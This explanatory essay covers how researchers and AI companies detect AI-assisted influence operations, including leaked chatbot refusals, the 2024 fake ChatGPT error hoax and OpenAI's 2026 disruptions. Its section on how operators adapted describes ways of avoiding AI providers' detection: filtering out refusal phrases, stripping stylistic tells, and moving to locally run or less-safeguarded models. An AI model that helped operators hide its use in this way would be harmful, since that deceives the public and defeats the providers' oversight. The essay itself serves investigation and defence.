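Even the claim about the text needs checking, because a person may be quoting ChatGPT or may have invented the message. The surrounding posts often show which. Yang and Menczer examined 100 accounts by hand and judged that 76 were people quoting ChatGPT. The best evidence is a matching answer in the AI company's records, such as those OpenAI found for Bad Grammar's Telegram comments.

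A posted refusal doesn't prove that software runs the account, because people can paste refusals by hand. Investigators rely mostly on timing and look for activity a person could hardly keep up, such as hundreds of posts an hour or instant replies at any time of day. Many operations use both people and software. A Cambodian romance scam in OpenAI's February 2026 report first sent its targets to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It then moved them to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT sent some messages and software using the API sent others, so a refusal from the operation could have come from either.

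Evidence of a network has to come from several accounts. The fox8 accounts linked to the same three websites and followed one another. Shared links also raise the probability that any one account is a bot. Suppose that 24 of every 100 accounts posting the phrase are bots, as Yang and Menczer's hand check suggested, and that a bot is 20 times as likely as a person to link to an obscure website, a figure invented for this example. If an account has done both, the odds that it is a bot are 480 (24 × 20) to 76, a probability of about 86%.

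The claim that a state was behind an operation is the hardest to support. The language of the prompts, working hours and login records help, but operators can hide their location with a VPN, and tracing an operation to a country doesn't show that its government was involved. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. OpenAI concluded that the accounts very likely originated in Russia. It named no Russian agency, and it could not determine how the operators were related to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

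### The fake error message of June 2024

On 18 June 2024, an X account named hisvault.eth was arguing with another user when it posted what looked like a ChatGPT error message. The message implied that the account's ChatGPT credits had run out, as The Daily Dot's *‘FSB forgot to pay its bill’* reported at the time. It gave the origin as "RU" and included a prompt in Russian to argue in English for the Trump administration, though Trump was not in office that June. Users joked that the FSB, Russia's security service, had forgotten to pay its bill. The account replied that this wasn't funny, and when someone asked about Trump, it praised him.

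The message was fake. It imitated JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, but broke the format's rules and misnamed OpenAI's GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concludes that the message could not have come from the company's models and that someone apparently wrote it by hand. The activity likely originated in the United States.

The account really had used ChatGPT, though. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had written its short, hostile replies to other users, on subjects from fantasy gaming and motorcycles to whether the world is flat. The operator had mostly told the model to be argumentative and showed no consistent ideology. One reply included an insult that the model had not written, so a person or another program must have changed the text before the account posted it. People were right to suspect that a chatbot was writing for the account, but wrong to link it to Russia.

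The formatting errors show that OpenAI's API did not send the message in that form, but they don't show that a person typed it. An operator's own program, or a service that connects bots to several models, could produce a malformed error message with the wrong model name. OpenAI's conclusion is more convincing because the company could also examine what the user had asked its models to write.

The original post received five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times as far, discussion then spread to LinkedIn and Reddit, and journalists sent inquiries. OpenAI put the hoax at the upper end of Category 3. None of the five real operations it had exposed less than three weeks earlier had passed Category 2. OpenAI thought the hoax appealed to people partly because they already believed Russian trolls could be laughably inept.

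Such a message is easy to fake because it is plain text with no proof of where it came from. X users soon posted their own versions of the error, including one with a prompt about pineapple on pizza. A more careful hoaxer could ask ChatGPT, in Russian, for something it is sure to refuse and then post the genuine refusal. OpenAI's records would contain a match, and only the user's other activity might reveal the hoax.

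### Incompetent operators, or only the careless ones

The genuine slips may mean that AI has not made influence operators competent, since they still publish text without reading it. Or the slips may expose only the careless operators, while others use the same tools without anyone noticing.

A collection of posted refusals could make operators as a group look more careless than they are. Suppose that 100 operations each publish 1,000 posts, and that half of them use a filter that catches 99% of refusals while the rest have no filter. By the leak rates worked out earlier, each operation without a filter has a 99% chance of posting at least one refusal, and each operation with one has a 5% chance. A search for refusals would then find about 50 operations without a filter and two or three with one. Roughly 95% of the operations it found would have no filter, compared with half of all the operations.

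To support the first reading, investigators need operations they found in some other way. The Burke Institute is one, and its website was full of mistakes. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site attributed to experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. The site credited one, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science. Another called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition," apparently because a machine translation had left the Slavic word for a traffic light unchanged. Yet the people using ChatGPT to promote the site were careful about text they knew might give them away, and had told it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

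Most operators may not lack good text. In a campaign that OpenAI called Fish Food, some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts posting them mattered more than the use of AI.

But OpenAI's records are a selective sample too. They cover only people who chose its products, and the easiest users to recognize are those who tell the model what they are doing. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, cautioned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* that "we should not over-index" on the company's 2024 findings. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that China-linked accounts had stirred up opposition to American data centers. Linvill questioned whether China would use OpenAI if it were serious about influencing the debate, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked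 accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI was not a neutral party because it was itself seeking money for data centers.

The second reading is the safer interpretation of the posted refusals. Cases like the Burke Institute support the first reading somewhat, but only for operations that OpenAI can see.

### How operators adapted

The simplest precaution is a filter that discards any answer containing phrases such as "as an AI language model." It is hard to know how many operators use one, because outsiders can't tell a working filter from a model that never refused. A list of phrases from 2023 would miss many refusals from 2026 models, which rarely apologize or mention being an AI. An operator could instead have a second model check whether each answer is a usable comment, which would also work in languages the operator can't read.

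Some operators remove subtler signs of AI use. A scam network in OpenAI's October 2025 report either told ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes or deleted them by hand before publishing. People online had discussed em-dashes for months as a possible sign of AI writing, and OpenAI inferred that the scammers had followed the discussion. Investigators lose little from this, because many people use em-dashes and a refusal was always much stronger evidence.

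A bigger change is to use a model with fewer safeguards. The pro-Trump network that Linvill and Warren studied did this in 2024, although it kept leaking notes about its instructions. Operators can also run a model on their own computers, in which case no AI company has a record of the prompts or can ban the user.

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations." The status reports suggested that Chinese law enforcement had launched the campaign anyway, without OpenAI's models. They also described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. Its tactics included forging documents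 and impersonating US officials to intimidate critics. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these tactics, but much of the evidence for the effort's size comes from the user.

The refusal therefore doesn't seem to have prevented the campaign. It also never appeared in public, because the user had asked for a plan rather than a comment to post. OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user came back for help with paperwork.

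Operators also divide their work among several models, which leaves each company with only part of the evidence. Stop News used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' tools. OpenAI used a published report by Anthropic, which makes Claude, to link A2Z to the operator of a campaign Anthropic had disrupted in 2025. In July 2026, investigators found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026).

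### How investigators work now

AI companies start their investigations with their own account records. A single prompt is often ambiguous, since honest users also translate texts and build websites, so OpenAI looks for patterns in a user's activity over time. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI's investigators began with AI-generated social media posts and found them on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. The posts led them to the institute's website. One user's requests for logos led them to a dozen Telegram channels aimed at readers in five countries. These channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than the institute's own accounts seem to have had. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

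Operators' own paperwork has become a valuable source. Besides the Chinese status reports, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed the precautions they were taking. They also used the same ChatGPT accounts to request code to automate logins on several social media platforms. Such documents can show who does the work and what their superiors want, which a leaked refusal almost never does, but they can also contain boasts.

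Researchers outside the companies have to rely on public behavior. Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, argues that methods based on wording may struggle with text from modern language models. The detectors Yang and Menczer tried in 2023 had this problem. Ferrara recommends combining evidence from several platforms about how accounts behave and connect. A model can word the same argument in many ways, but accounts promoting a website still have to link to it. Behavior can mislead too, because some real users post like bots and operators can change their accounts' habits. Ferrara's survey is more than three years old, so it is more useful for choosing which signals to look for than for judging how well today's detectors work.

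Some useful checks need no software. For example, the Burke Institute's website listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, but none of them had heard of the institute.

Investigators also pass leads to one another. Half of the influence and abuse cases in OpenAI's October 2024 report began with outside reporting or research. WhatsApp provided the first lead on a Cambodian scam operation that OpenAI described in July 2026, and OpenAI then shared further signals with industry partners and authorities (*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026). A messaging service can see whom an account contacts, while an AI company can see what the user asked a model to write.

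### The "false front" operations of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that hid behind seemingly independent people and organizations. OpenAI named the Russian campaign Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the company rated the Russian campaign Category 5 and the Iranian one Category 4. OpenAI had previously rated Sponsored Discontent Category 4, but according to Lautman, it had never before reported disrupting a Category 5 operation.

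Dark Clark's front was the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Operators in Russia hired and paid local researchers through an invented person named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees seem to have done their research in good faith, without knowing whom they worked for. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, and most of its material appeared to be the staff's original work. Searching for chatbot phrases would have been little help in finding articles that people had written.

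The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). During protests in Bolivia in May, for example, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

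The Category 5 rating is based on a different episode. The operators reported impersonating an education authority in Peru and persuading schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one of these events. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

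The press reports and the politician's response are public, but the story of the impersonation comes from the operators, who also took credit for events they had not caused. If they exaggerated their role in Peru, the rating is too high. Linvill told NPR that the operators, like many other people, had used AI as a shortcut, and that doing so helped get them caught.

The Iranian campaign made more use of AI in its public-facing work. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven fake journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. An editor is likely to notice a stray refusal in a submitted article, a check that automated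 replies lack. Linvill thought AI had helped the articles seem authentic, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier.

The fake journalists also left traces outside their articles. One of them, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelancer. X's information about his account showed that it connected through a "West Asia android app," and Instagram's placed him in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). But OpenAI did not conclude that the Iranian state was responsible. Its investigators thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, which they could not identify.
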